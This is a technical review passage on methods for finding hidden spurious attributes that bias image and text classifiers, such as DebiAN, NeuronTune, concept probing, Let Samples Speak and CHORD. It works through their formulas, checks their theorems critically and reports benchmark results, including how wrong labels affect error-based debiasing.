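Li and Xu respond to this problem by pointing out that the penalty is soft, so it allows some overlap. A strict constraint was hard to optimise and gave low cosines with the hidden attribute. They also trained the generators on data with the same 90% correlation as the classifier's data, and the cosine with the hidden attribute stayed about the same (0.24 instead of 0.23). But they still got the class direction from a joint fit to all the attribute labels on balanced data. Someone who doesn't know the hidden attribute couldn't do this, so the experiment doesn't test the case in the example.

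The attributes found also depend on the choice of latent space. The face generator has two, one for its random input and one after several layers of processing, in which attributes are easier to separate. Li and Xu found baldness and hair length in the second space but not in the first. The classifier was the same, so the difference came from the space in which they required the directions to be perpendicular.

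Their most convincing remedy is to use a generator that produces only one class. A generator trained on cats can't turn a cat into a dog, so the search needs no orthogonality penalty. With such generators, they found that a cat classifier responded to the shade of the fur, a tower classifier to whether the tower was the Eiffel Tower, and a bedroom classifier to the number of beds. Using such a generator corresponds to comparing mistakes and correct predictions separately for each class. The search can still return an attribute that makes the animal harder to recognise.

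### A second network that sorts images into groups

*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) uses real images instead of generated ones. Its method, DebiAN, trains a second network, the *discoverer*, to split the images into two groups on which the classifier has different true positive rates. For each image, the discoverer outputs a probability *d*ᵢ that the image belongs to group 1 rather than group 0. The true positive rate for a class is the share of its images that the classifier labels correctly. A fairness criterion called equal opportunity requires this rate to be the same in both groups.

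Counting correct predictions gives no gradient to train on, so Li and colleagues use the probability *p*ᵢ that the classifier assigns to the correct class. Among the images of one class, its weighted averages in the two groups are

*P*₁ = Σ*d*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ*d*ᵢ and *P*₀ = Σ(1 − *d*ᵢ)*p*ᵢ / Σ(1 − *d*ᵢ).

The discoverer's first loss rewards a large gap between them:

*L*_EOV = −log |*P*₁ − *P*₀|.

This loss has a useless solution. If the discoverer puts every image in group 1, both sums in *P*₀ are zero. The code adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so *P*₀ becomes 0, and the "gap" is simply the average probability for the whole class, which may be above 0.9. A second loss penalises lopsided groups:

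*L*_UA = −log (1 − |Σ(2*d*ᵢ − 1)| / *n*),

where *n* is the number of images. If *s* is the share of images in the smaller group, the expression in brackets equals 2*s*. The two losses therefore add up to

−log (gap × 2*s*),

and the discoverer maximises the gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group.

To repair a classifier, Li and colleagues train the two networks in turn. While the discoverer is fixed, the classifier minimises

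*L*_RCE = −(1/*n*) · Σ (1 + *W*ᵢ) log *p*ᵢ,

where *W*ᵢ is the discoverer's probability that image *i* belongs to the group with the lower average. An image that certainly belongs to this group counts double. Then the classifier stays fixed while the discoverer looks for the bias that remains.

To audit an existing classifier, they train only the discoverer, on the classifier's training images. This can work even if the classifier gets all of them right, because it may still be more confident about some than others.

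### The preference for equal groups

The penalty on lopsided groups rules out the useless solution, but it also favours attributes that divide a class evenly. Suppose 5% of the waterbirds are on land, and the classifier's average probability for the correct class is 0.95 on water and 0.60 on land. Splitting by background gives a gap of 0.35 and a product of 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.035. Suppose also that half of the pictures are slightly blurred, which lowers the average probability by 0.04. Splitting by blur gives a gap of 0.04 and a product of 0.04 × 1 = 0.04. The discoverer would choose blur, although the background changes the classifier's average probability by almost nine times as much.

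A discoverer that could put any image in either group would always split the images into equal halves at the classifier's median confidence, whatever caused the low confidence. Suppose the larger group has the higher probabilities. The gap times *s* then equals the amount by which that group's average exceeds the class average. Moving the least confident image out of the larger group raises its average, so the product keeps growing until the groups are equal in size.

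The discoverer can find something more meaningful only because it has to recognise the groups from the pictures. Li and colleagues make a similar point against the objection that their method just selects difficult examples. They report that the discoverer also sorts unseen test images, and that focal loss, a standard way of giving difficult examples more weight, did worse than ordinary training on coloured digits.

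They acknowledge that the penalty can make the correct groups harder to find, since the groups are usually unequal. They nevertheless found it worth including:

| Test | Ordinary training | DebiAN without the penalty | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on two colours, average of four cases | 57.4% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Hair colour in CelebA, worst group by gender | 37.9% | 38.5% | 52.9% |
| Gender in CelebA, worst group by lipstick | 53.9% | 58.1% | 61.7% |

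For hair colour, removing the penalty eliminated nearly all the improvement. But higher worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the discoverer separated men from women. If it had split the blond people at the median confidence, most of the blond men would probably have been in the less confident half. Training would then have given extra weight to those men and to many of the blond women.

### What the discoverer found

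Li and colleagues introduced the two-coloured digits on which Nahon and colleagues later tested their method. With DebiAN, accuracy was 95.6% when only the right colour, the weaker cue, conflicted with the digit. When only the left colour conflicted, accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 27.5% under ordinary training. When both conflicted, it was 16.0%, compared with 5.2%. DebiAN therefore made the network rely much less on the left colour, but the network still misclassified most digits when both colours were misleading.

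This test also allows a direct check on the groups, because the colours are known. After the first pass through the training data, the discoverer correctly classified whether each colour matched the digit in about 60% to 70% of the test images. The amplified network from *Learning from Failure* was right nearly 100% of the time for the left colour but 50%, or chance level, for the right one. The discoverer's accuracy then gradually fell towards 50%. Li and colleagues attribute this fall to training the discoverer and the classifier in turns, since the classifier was losing the bias that the discoverer was being trained to detect.

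DebiAN had the highest accuracy of the methods compared on several datasets with a known bias. On photographs of people performing actions in unusual places, it reached 69.9%, compared with 51.9% for ordinary training. The gain was much smaller for a classifier trained on one collection of scene photographs and tested on another (80.0% against 79.3%).

The discoverer's groupings also suggested some biases that nobody had planted. The discoverer divided women's faces by how much hair was visible, even among pictures of the same person, and the gender classifier was less confident when less hair was visible. The groups of bedroom photographs differed in bed size, and the groups of restaurant photographs differed in whether the tables were indoors or outdoors. These descriptions come from inspecting the images and heatmaps of the discoverer's decisions, so they are less certain than the results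 for the coloured digits.

### Cancelling the class between two directions

A third approach, from Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) in *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, also searches a generator's latent space but avoids both penalties. It uses the tilt of the class boundary to find the hidden attribute. If most of the smiling people in the training data are women, a boundary fitted to "smiling" also partly separates women from men. The extent depends on the regularisation, a penalty on large weights. They therefore fit the boundary twice, with weak and strong regularisation, and subtract a multiple of one boundary's normal vector from the other's so that smiling cancels out.

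Their simulations used nine bias-aligned examples for every bias-conflicting one. The hidden attribute's part of the normal was about 0.09 times as long as the class's part under weak regularisation and 0.25 times as long under strong regularisation. If we scale each normal so that the class's part is 1, the two normals are (1, 0.09) and (1, 0.25). Subtracting the first from the second gives (0, 0.16), which contains only the hidden attribute.

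They then use this direction to train a new classifier. They move each training image both ways along it by random amounts and train a network to give both versions the same embedding. Finally, they fit a linear classifier to these embeddings.

When the class was smiling and the hidden attribute was gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.1% to 81.9%, compared with 77.5% for *Learning from Failure*. For blond hair, it rose only from 73.3% to 74.5%. The paper reports a large gain for photographs of dogs and cats, but all 21 figures in the table of those results also appear in its results for faces with half of the class labels removed. One of the two sets is probably a copying error.

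### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang, He and colleagues support the subtraction with a theorem. It assumes that the latent vector has two parts, one depending only on the class *y* and the other only on the hidden attribute *s*, where *y* and *s* are each +1 or −1. The first part is normally distributed around *y* and the second around *s*, with independent noise. In a fraction β of the examples, *s* = *y*.

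The first part of the theorem is that the fitted boundary uses the hidden attribute whenever β is above one half. Let *w*_y and *w*_s be the boundary's weights on the two parts. At *w*_s = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to *w*_s is (1 − 2β) times a positive number. This is negative when β is above one half, so increasing *w*_s from zero reduces the loss, and the best value of *w*_s can't be zero.

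The second statement is that some multiples of the two normals cancel the class. If the two fits have weights (*w*_y1, *w*_s1) and (*w*_y2, *w*_s2), the multiples are

*c*₁ = *w*_y2/*D* and *c*₂ = *w*_y1/*D*, with *D* = *w*_y2*w*_s1 − *w*_y1*w*_s2.

Then *c*₁ times the first normal minus *c*₂ times the second equals (0, 1). This requires *D* to be nonzero, so the two normals must not be parallel. The proof divides by *D* without showing that it is nonzero. The simulations suggest that the normals are usually not parallel, since the share of the hidden attribute grew with the regularisation in most cases.

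If *D* is not zero, suitable multiples exist by the theorem, but calculating them requires knowing which part of the latent vector belongs to the class, and nobody knows this for a real generator. Zhang, He and colleagues therefore try multiples between 0.5 and 1.5 in steps of 0.1. With each multiple, they edit 100 training images in both directions and use CLIP to classify whether the people are smiling. They keep the multiple that changes CLIP's classifications least. A person could also classify the images.

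The search has to be precise because the subtraction removes a large component and leaves a small one. In the example, a multiple of 0.95 instead of 1 gives (0.05, 0.16), which is about 17 degrees away from the hidden attribute. The result also depends on how CLIP recognises a smile. If it relied on gender, the multiple that changed its answers least might not be the one that kept the smile constant.

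CLIP or the human judge thus provides the information that Li and Xu's method gets from orthogonality. Zhang, He and colleagues acknowledge that some such information is necessary and cite an earlier proof that class labels alone can't guarantee a fair classifier.

The theorem assumes a single hidden attribute. In one experiment, smiling correlated with both gender and age, and the edited faces changed in both at once. The method had found a mixture of the two and could not separate them.

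The method also doesn't examine any particular classifier. The two normals come from the class labels and the generator, and the search for the multiple uses only CLIP or a person. The method could therefore return an attribute that correlates with the class in the data but has no effect on the classifier someone wants to audit.

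## Finding the attribute in the classifier's own internal features

Fitting a boundary between mistakes and correct predictions in the classifier's own last-layer embedding only recovers the classifier's decision boundary, which combines the bird with the background. Separating the two requires splitting the embedding into parts, such as single neurons or recurring patterns of activation. An attribute found this way is at least something the classifier itself represents, which is not guaranteed when searching CLIP or an image generator.

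### Scoring neurons by their activation on mistakes

Each coordinate of the last-layer embedding is the output, or activation, of one neuron. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, give neuron *i* a score for each class *y*:

δᵢ(*y*) = median activation on misclassified examples of *y* − median activation on correctly classified examples of *y*.

A neuron that responds to forests will usually have a positive score for waterbirds, because the waterbird pictures that the classifier gets wrong mostly show forests. NeuronTune sets a neuron to zero if its score is positive for any class. It then retrains the last layer on the remaining neurons and alternates between scoring and retraining.

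The scores for one class are the coordinates of the displacement between correct predictions and mistakes, computed with medians instead of averages. NeuronTune keeps only the sign of each coordinate.

The theory behind the score assumes that each example consists of a core part *x*_core and a spurious part *x*_spu, related to the class *y* by

*y* = β·*x*_core + ε_core and *x*_spu = ±γ*y* + ε_spu.

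Here β and γ are vectors of length 1, and ε_core and ε_spu are random noise. The sign is plus for bias-aligned examples, which occur with probability *p*, and minus for bias-conflicting ones. The network is linear and learns to output +μ for one class and −μ for the other. Neuron *i* has the activation **c**ᵢ·*x*_core + **s**ᵢ·*x*_spu, where **c**ᵢ and **s**ᵢ are its weights on the two parts.

For the class with *y* = μ, the theorem gives

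δᵢ ≈ −2μ(γ·**s**ᵢ).

The spurious part contributes about μ(γ·**s**ᵢ) to the median activation of correct predictions, because most of them are bias-aligned, and about −μ(γ·**s**ᵢ) to the median activation of mistakes, because most of those are bias-conflicting. The core part contributes equally to both medians, so it cancels. The score is therefore positive when the neuron responds to the spurious feature that usually accompanies the other class.

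### What the theorem assumes

To show that most mistakes are conflicting, Zheng and colleagues assume that *p* > 3/4 and that the core noise is much larger than the spurious noise. They calculate that the trained network then puts a weight of

*z* = (2*p* − 1)η²_core / (η²_core + η²_spu)

on the spurious feature and 1 − *z* on the core feature, where η²_core and η²_spu are the noise variances. The average output for a conflicting example of the class is (1 − *z*)μ − *z*μ, or (1 − 2*z*)μ, which has the wrong sign if *z* is above one half. With *p* = 0.95 and ten times as much core noise as spurious noise, *z* is 0.82 and the average output is −0.64μ.

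The conditions thus describe a classifier that gets most conflicting examples wrong. The ordinary Waterbirds classifier in their comparison does not fit, since it gets 72.6% of its worst group right even though *p* is 0.95 in its training data. The formula for *z* also leaves out a term. Solving the least-squares problem exactly gives a smaller *z* that depends on how much the core feature varies, so *p* > 3/4 is not always enough.

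The sign of the score is correct under much weaker assumptions. If the uniformity condition holds, the core part cancels, and the medians are in the right order whenever conflicting examples are more common among the mistakes than among the correct predictions, even if they are a minority in both.

### Telling a water neuron from a bird neuron

A neuron that responds to water should also be removed, because the classifier relies on water to recognise waterbirds. But most correctly classified waterbirds are on water, so this neuron is more active on correct predictions and its score for waterbirds is negative. A neuron that responds to webbed feet may also have a negative score, because the classifier is more often right about waterbirds whose feet are visible. Within the waterbird class, the sign of the score therefore doesn't distinguish the two neurons.

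NeuronTune catches the water neuron only because it also computes scores for landbirds. The theorem's derivation covers the class with *y* = μ, and for the other class the same argument gives +2μ(γ·**s**ᵢ). Every neuron with some response to the spurious feature therefore has a positive score for one of the two classes. Unfortunately, this can also happen to a neuron for a core feature, as in this example with invented activations:

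| Neuron responds to | Waterbirds, correct | Waterbirds, wrong | Score | Landbirds, correct | Landbirds, wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.7 |
| Land | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| Webbed feet | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |

The landbirds that the classifier gets wrong include some that look like waterbirds, so they activate the webbed-feet neuron slightly more. NeuronTune would suppress all three neurons in the table because its default threshold is zero, although the size of their scores would separate them. Zheng and colleagues argue that in a well-defined task, a neuron biased for one class can't be a core feature of another, but webbed feet are a counterexample.

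With that threshold, a neuron unrelated to the mistakes can also be suppressed by chance. It has about an even chance of a positive score in each class, so if the two scores are independent, it has a 75% chance of being suppressed. In an artificial test with one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate and one pure noise coordinate, the researchers suppressed both the spurious and the noise coordinates.

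They also inspected real neurons, and the results fit this analysis. For waterbirds, the lowest-scoring neurons responded to bird features and to water, and the highest-scoring ones responded to land. For landbirds, the highest-scoring neurons responded to water. For dark-haired people in CelebA, the highest-scoring neurons responded only to women. For blond people, some of the highest-scoring neurons responded to pictures with slightly darker hair or backgrounds, although hair colour defines the class.

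### What suppressing the neurons achieved

Zheng and colleagues also prove that suppression and retraining bring the classifier closer to an unbiased one, but the proof makes the doubtful assumption that β·**c**ᵢ and γ·**s**ᵢ are about equal for every neuron. If they were, multiplying both by the last layer's weights and summing over the neurons would show that the original classifier has roughly equal weights on the core and spurious features. This contradicts their result that the weights are 1 − *z* and *z*, with *z* close to 1. Even in the theorem, retraining doesn't change the weight on the spurious feature.

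The experiments are more convincing. They include two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the hidden attribute is the presence of negation. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the hidden attribute is the mention of a demographic group. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
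|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Last layer retrained, no suppression | 82.7% | 53.9% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| NeuronTune, scores from training data | 78.0% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 80.0% |
| NeuronTune, scores from validation data | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 82.4% |

The retraining used equal numbers of examples from each class, which accounts for nearly all of the gain on CivilComments. On CelebA, suppression itself added 29 points. Scoring neurons on the training data worked much worse, presumably because the classifier makes so few mistakes on it.

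The method needed no group labels, even to choose between versions of the classifier. Zheng and colleagues chose the version with the largest sum of absolute scores over all neurons and classes.

Suppression also had to be complete. On CelebA, with half of the validation data used for retraining, worst-group accuracy was 87.3% when the researchers set the neurons to zero but only 71.5% when they kept 20% of the activation, about the same as with no suppression. The retrained layer can compensate for a weakened neuron by giving it a larger weight.

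This crude criterion may work so well because the embedding has about two thousand coordinates and represents the core features many times over. The criterion removes nearly every neuron that clearly responds to the background, along with many useful ones, but enough useful ones remain. This is good for retraining, but the list of suppressed neurons describes the hidden attribute poorly because it includes so many useful ones.

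### Probing the classifier with a gradient step

Vitry and colleagues look for the attribute in patterns across many neurons. They cut the images that the classifier assigns to a class into patches and collect the activations for each patch. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate each patch's activations as a weighted sum of ten fixed vectors, called concepts, with no negative weights. Because a concept can only add to the activations, it tends to represent something visible, such as bamboo or waves.

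The next step is to find out which concepts the classifier would need to correct its mistakes. For a misclassified image with activations *a* and true class *y*, they calculate

*a*′ = *a* − *d*∇*L*,

where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and *d* is the step size. This changes the activations so that the true class becomes more likely, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. They then set any negative activations to zero and decompose *a*′ into the same concepts. A concept counts as active if its coefficient is above zero.

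For the class "waterbird", a false negative is a waterbird that the classifier calls a landbird, and a false positive is a landbird that it calls a waterbird. The bias score of a concept is

*S* = ½ [(average increase in its activity on false negatives) + (average decrease on false positives)],

where activity is 1 if the concept is active and 0 if not. The reasoning is that a misclassified waterbird still has the features of a waterbird, so what the classifier misses is probably the water. A landbird that it calls a waterbird lacks those features, so the mistake probably comes from the water in the picture. The step should therefore add the water concept in one case and remove it in the other.

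In a two-class network with a linear last layer, the step moves all false negatives in one direction and all false positives in the opposite direction, both fixed by the last layer's weights. Vitry and colleagues use a step size of 20,000, which probably makes the step far longer than the original vector of activations. If so, the concepts active after the step are the same for every false negative, and likewise for every false positive. For a concept that the step always adds to false negatives if it is missing, and always removes from false positives if it is present, the score becomes

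*S* = ½ (1 + share of false positives with the concept − share of false negatives with it).

This would explain why the score's reliability increased with the step size and then levelled off. It would also mean that the researchers' threshold of 0.55 flags a concept only if it is at least 10 percentage points more common among false positives than among false negatives.

The formula makes the probe better than NeuronTune at telling water from bird features. If water is present in 90% of the false positives and 10% of the false negatives, its score is ½(1 + 0.9 − 0.1), or 0.9. If a waterbird's beak is visible in 80% of the false negatives, and something similar in 20% of the false positives, the beak's score is only 0.2. The beak scores lower because the formula compares misclassified landbirds with misclassified waterbirds, and a core feature is normally more common in its own class. NeuronTune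 doesn't use this difference between classes because it compares waterbirds with other waterbirds.

The comparison fails if the mistakes are mainly due to the birds themselves. If the misclassified waterbirds have hidden beaks and the misclassified landbirds have gull-like beaks, the shares could be 40% and 60%. The beak would then score 0.6, and the method would flag it.

### How well the flagged concepts match known biases

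On Waterbirds, where the bird's pixels are known, Vitry and colleagues measured the share of background pixels in the patches that most activate each concept. That share averaged over 80% for concepts with a score above 0.55. They chose the 0.55 threshold from this comparison, so the comparison doesn't test it independently.

They also measured how strongly each concept's activity correlated with the attribute labels on test images, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1. Among statistically significant pairs, the average correlation on Waterbirds was 0.39 for flagged concepts and 0.15 for other pairs. On CelebA, the averages were 0.16 and 0.12, a small difference. Some of the flagged CelebA concepts responded to hair, including its length and texture. The image patches for these concepts also show hair colour, so the concepts mix a likely sign of gender with the feature that defines the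 class.

The method found more than one background concept. For landbirds, dense vegetation appeared consistently across training runs and autumn leaves in about half of them. For waterbirds, open water was common and coastlines appeared in about a fifth of the runs. A single boundary would have merged these concepts into one direction.

To test whether the classifier relies on the flagged concepts, the researchers subtracted them from the activations of new images and rescaled the activations to their original length, without retraining the classifier. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds, while removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA, it rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random removal gave 45.4%, but with a spread of 17.9 points, so the comparison is less certain.

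The results on coloured digits were worse. The flagged concepts correlated with colour, but removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the audit set. Vitry and colleagues suspect that the flagged concepts also contained information about the digits' shapes.

They also audited a network trained on digits whose colours were unrelated to the class. At the usual threshold of 0.55, the method flagged one or two concepts on average. They conclude that it doesn't invent biases, because no concept scored above 0.7 and the flagged ones hardly correlated with colour. But someone who didn't know the network was unbiased would have had a false alarm, and removing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with one audit set and to 75.5% with another.

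Sometimes no concept corresponds to a bias. The digit 9 was usually grey, but none of the ten training runs produced a flagged concept for that digit. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network treats grey as the default colour and hardly encodes it. A decomposition that only adds components together can't represent the absence of a colour.

### Assigning examples to the nearest class average

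*Let Samples Speak* uses distances in the classifier's embedding instead of its predictions. It calculates the average embedding *C*_k of each class *k* and checks whether each example is closer to the average of its own class or to that of another. For an example *x* of class *y*, the relative distance is

*d*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *C*_y‖² − ‖*x* − *C*_q‖²,

where *q* is the other class whose average is closest. If *d* is positive, the example lies closer to the wrong average, and the method treats it as bias-conflicting. This resembles Nahon and colleagues' use of Voronoi cells, but it doesn't require finding the right moment during training.

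For two classes, the points with *d*(*x*) = 0 form a flat boundary halfway between the two averages. The method thus replaces the classifier's mistakes with those of a simpler classifier built from the same embedding. This simpler classifier could depend more on the background than the original does.

The paper proves two theorems for a simple model in which an example is

*x* = (*Ba*, *y*, noise).

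The class *y* and the hidden attribute *a* are each +1 or −1, they agree with probability ρ, and *B* is the strength of the attribute. The average embedding of class *y* is then ((2ρ − 1)*By*, *y*, 0). Inserting this into the relative distance gives

*d* = −4[1 + (2ρ − 1)*B*²] for aligned examples and *d* = −4[1 − (2ρ − 1)*B*²] for conflicting ones.

The distance is always negative for aligned examples. For conflicting ones, it is positive if (2ρ − 1)*B*² > 1, which is the same as the paper's condition 1 − (2ρ − 1)²*B*⁴ < 0. By the first theorem, the sign of *d* then separates the two groups of a class perfectly.

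The second theorem, which has the same condition, states that the midpoint of the two parts' averages equals the average that the class would have if *a* and *y* were unrelated. In the model, these averages are (*By*, *y*, 0) and (−*By*, *y*, 0), so their midpoint is (0, *y*, 0), which no longer contains the hidden attribute.

The attribute must be stronger when the correlation is weaker. The core feature has strength 1, so *B* has to exceed 1.05 when ρ is 0.95, 1.41 when ρ is 0.75, and 2.24 when ρ is 0.6. When ρ is 0.5, no value of *B* is enough. The paper acknowledges that weaker biases may limit the method.

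A more serious simplification is that the core feature is exactly *y* for every example, so no bird is harder to recognise than another. If its strength instead varied from bird to bird around an average of 1, then with ρ = 0.95 and *B* = 1.2, a conflicting bird would be closer to the wrong average only if its core feature were weaker than about 1.3. An unusually recognisable puffin in a forest would stay with the aligned examples. With enough variation, some poorly visible birds on their usual background would also be placed in the conflicting part.

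### Removing the attribute from the embedding

Once it has the midpoint for each class, *Let Samples Speak* learns one transformation for all classes that moves every example towards the midpoint of its class. The transformation can only stretch or shrink each coordinate around a fixed value. In the model, the best such transformation keeps the core coordinate and shrinks the others to zero.

This works only if the attribute has its own embedding coordinates. If the background changed the embedding along (1, 1) and the bird type changed it along (1, −1), shrinking either coordinate would weaken the information about both.

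The method then trains a new last layer on the transformed embeddings, using equal numbers of examples from the two parts of the data. From the conflicting part, it uses only examples that the transformation has brought back to the average of their correct class, because the others may have wrong labels or be difficult for an unrelated reason.

Worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA, 73.1% on MultiNLI and 79.5% on CivilComments. On Waterbirds, using only the transformation gave 87.9%, and only balancing the two parts gave 86.9%. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, but average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%.

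The theorems don't explain the result on Waterbirds, though. The method learns its transformation on the validation images, which are balanced, so ρ is 0.5 and the condition fails for any *B*. With balanced groups, the ordinary class average should already be free of the background. But when the researchers replaced the examples in the two parts with random ones, which gives the ordinary average, worst-group accuracy fell to 74.0%. The split must therefore capture something the theoretical model leaves out. Perhaps the network represents the bird less clearly when the background is unusual.

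One of the paper's qualitative checks is also puzzling. Heatmaps on CelebA show attention moving from the hair to the face, and the paper lists hair colour as the bias it found, but hair colour is the class in the standard task. The description would fit a second experiment, in which gender was the class and hair colour was the hidden attribute. Worst-group accuracy in that experiment rose from 90.6% to 92.4%.

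### Taking candidate splits from other networks

The method in *Let Samples Speak* depends on how one network arranges its examples. If background and pose both pull examples towards the wrong average, the conflicting part mixes unusual backgrounds with unusual poses. In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this weakness with a method called CHORD. They reason that another network may arrange the same pictures so that the background is easier to distinguish from the pose.

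CHORD embeds the same images with several networks, such as CLIP and others trained without class labels. In each of these embeddings, called views, it splits every class by the relative distance. Later steps use only the resulting lists of examples, so CHORD doesn't need to translate directions between embeddings.

Another view rescales the classifier's own embedding, shrinking the directions along which examples of the same class vary most. Assigning examples to the nearest average in this view is close to using the boundary normal Σ⁻¹δ instead of the displacement, where δ is now the difference between the class averages.

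A split from another network may have nothing to do with the classifier's bias, so CHORD tests each one in the classifier's own embedding:

1. Calculate the midpoint between the averages of the two parts of each class.
2. Learn a transformation towards these midpoints, as in *Let Samples Speak*.
3. Keep the examples from the conflicting part that were closer to the wrong average in the classifier's own embedding and return to the right one after the transformation.

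The examples that pass become the minority group for retraining. For each view, CHORD divides a total weight of 1 equally among the classes, then divides each class's share equally among the examples kept in that class. If 50 waterbirds and 200 landbirds are kept, each waterbird gets a weight of 0.01 and each landbird 0.0025. CHORD then averages these weights over the views, so examples kept in several views appear more often in training.

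CHORD chooses better among the candidates that the simpler method already had, but the other views can't add conflicting examples that are already close to their own class average in the classifier's embedding.

### What the additional views gained

Worst-group accuracy improved on every benchmark:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Let Samples Speak* | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% | 70.2% |
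| CHORD | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 71.4% |

The gain was largest on CelebA, and it held up when Li and colleagues started from three separately trained classifiers. The average was 88.6%, compared with 82.9% when they used only the classifier's own embedding. Weighting all the selected examples equally, instead of by their support from different views, gave 86.8%.

In a test on recordings of actors expressing emotions, the researchers evaluated one classifier under five definitions of the groups, based on sex, race and age. Worst-group accuracy improved under all five, for instance from 52.6% to 64.5% for age quartiles. The researchers don't claim to have found five separate biases, and the improvements don't imply that they did, since giving more weight to difficult examples could help several groups at once.

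Li and colleagues used random splits to test how much the views contribute. On CelebA, replacing the splits from all six other networks with random ones of the same sizes lowered worst-group accuracy from 89.1% to 75.3%. With a single added view from CLIP, a random split lowered it much less, from 85.9% to 83.4%. Without the test in the classifier's embedding, the random split gave only 77.1%.

The test thus limits the damage from a bad split, but it doesn't show that a split reflects a bias. The two parts of a random split have nearly the same average, so their midpoint is essentially the class average. The transformation then shrinks the coordinates that vary most within the classes, which can move a difficult example back to its own class regardless of why it was difficult.

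CHORD can also start from a classifier's mistakes. In another experiment on CelebA, Li and colleagues split the examples by whether the audited classifier got them right. For the other views, they used the errors of a linear classifier trained on each embedding. Retraining on a balanced mix of mistakes and correct predictions, without further selection, gave a worst-group accuracy of 44.4%, below the 47.2% of ordinary training. Selecting the mistakes with the transformation test raised it to 82.3%, and adding the other views raised it to 84.5%. The relative distance had given 84.3% without the other views and 89.1% with them.

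## What happens when the assumptions fail

The raw mistakes on CelebA were a poor basis for retraining, evidently because many had little to do with gender. Such mistakes have several possible causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

### Wrong labels

A correct prediction is marked "incorrect" if the picture's label is wrong. For example, if someone labelled a landbird in a forest as a waterbird and the classifier answers "landbird", the answer counts as a mistake on a waterbird. Most such pictures are bias-aligned because most pictures are.

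Even a modest share of wrong labels can fill most of the error set with mislabeled examples. Suppose an audit set has the group sizes of the Waterbirds training set and the error rates from *Just Train Twice*, and 10% of its labels are wrong at random. About 350 landbirds on land would then be labeled "waterbird". The classifier would call nearly all of them landbirds, so they would make up about 85% of the apparent mistakes among examples labeled "waterbird". Real waterbirds on land would make up about 3%.

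These mislabelled pictures differ from correctly classified waterbirds in both the background and the bird, so the comparison returns a mixture of background and class. Anyone who looks at the most typical "mistakes" should notice the problem, because those pictures would show ordinary landbirds.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, measured how wrong labels affect two methods that retrain the last layer using mistakes. SELF keeps only the mistakes with the highest loss and retrains on those. RAD trains a heavily regularised last layer and gives extra weight to the examples that this layer gets wrong. The researchers flipped a share of the labels in the retraining data at random and recorded worst-group accuracy on clean test data:

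| Dataset and method | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Waterbirds, SELF after repair | 92.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Waterbirds, RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| Waterbirds, RAD after repair | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| CelebA, RAD | 83.9% | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| CelebA, RAD after repair | 83.9% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 79.5% |

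SELF collapsed first because a confident, correct prediction has a very high loss when the label is wrong, so it retrained mostly on mislabelled examples. That would explain why its accuracy fell far below guessing. The damage was much smaller on coloured digits, where RAD still reached 88.8% with 30% wrong labels.

Training the classifier with a loss function that is robust to wrong labels does not help. The classifier's predictions still differ from the wrong labels, so the mislabeled examples are counted among its mistakes.

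Stromberg and colleagues make the repair in the table before any retraining. For each example, they find its nearest neighbours in the embedding and replace its label with the most common label among them. Most neighbours of a mislabelled landbird are correctly labelled landbirds, so one round of voting corrects most of the errors. When more labels are wrong, the vote needs more neighbours. The method also needs an embedding that separates the classes well, and the researchers used one from a network trained on clean labels.

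This vote can erase the mistakes that reveal a hidden attribute. The nearest neighbours of a waterbird in a forest may be landbirds in forests, in which case the vote would relabel it as a landbird and turn an informative mistake into a correct prediction. With clean labels, relabelling hardly changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but the retraining data came from the validation set, where half of the waterbirds are on land. The risk is greater when only 5% are. It would be safer to use the vote to pick out suspicious labels and have a person check them.

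### Ordinary difficulty

Even with perfect labels, blur or an unusual pose causes some mistakes, which violates the uniformity condition. The same problem affects signals of difficulty other than mistakes.

In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) tested one such signal on the Waterbirds training images. A fully trained network gets nearly all of these right, so Kumar blurred each image heavily and recorded whether the predicted class changed. The idea is that the network classifies bias-aligned images by a shared rule but has to memorise the conflicting ones individually, so blurring should change its predictions on the conflicting images more often.

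The test flagged images whose prediction changed. It flagged 70.4% of the conflicting images, with similar rates for landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. But there are 19 times as many aligned images as conflicting ones, so only 169 of the 462 flagged images, or 36.6%, were conflicting.

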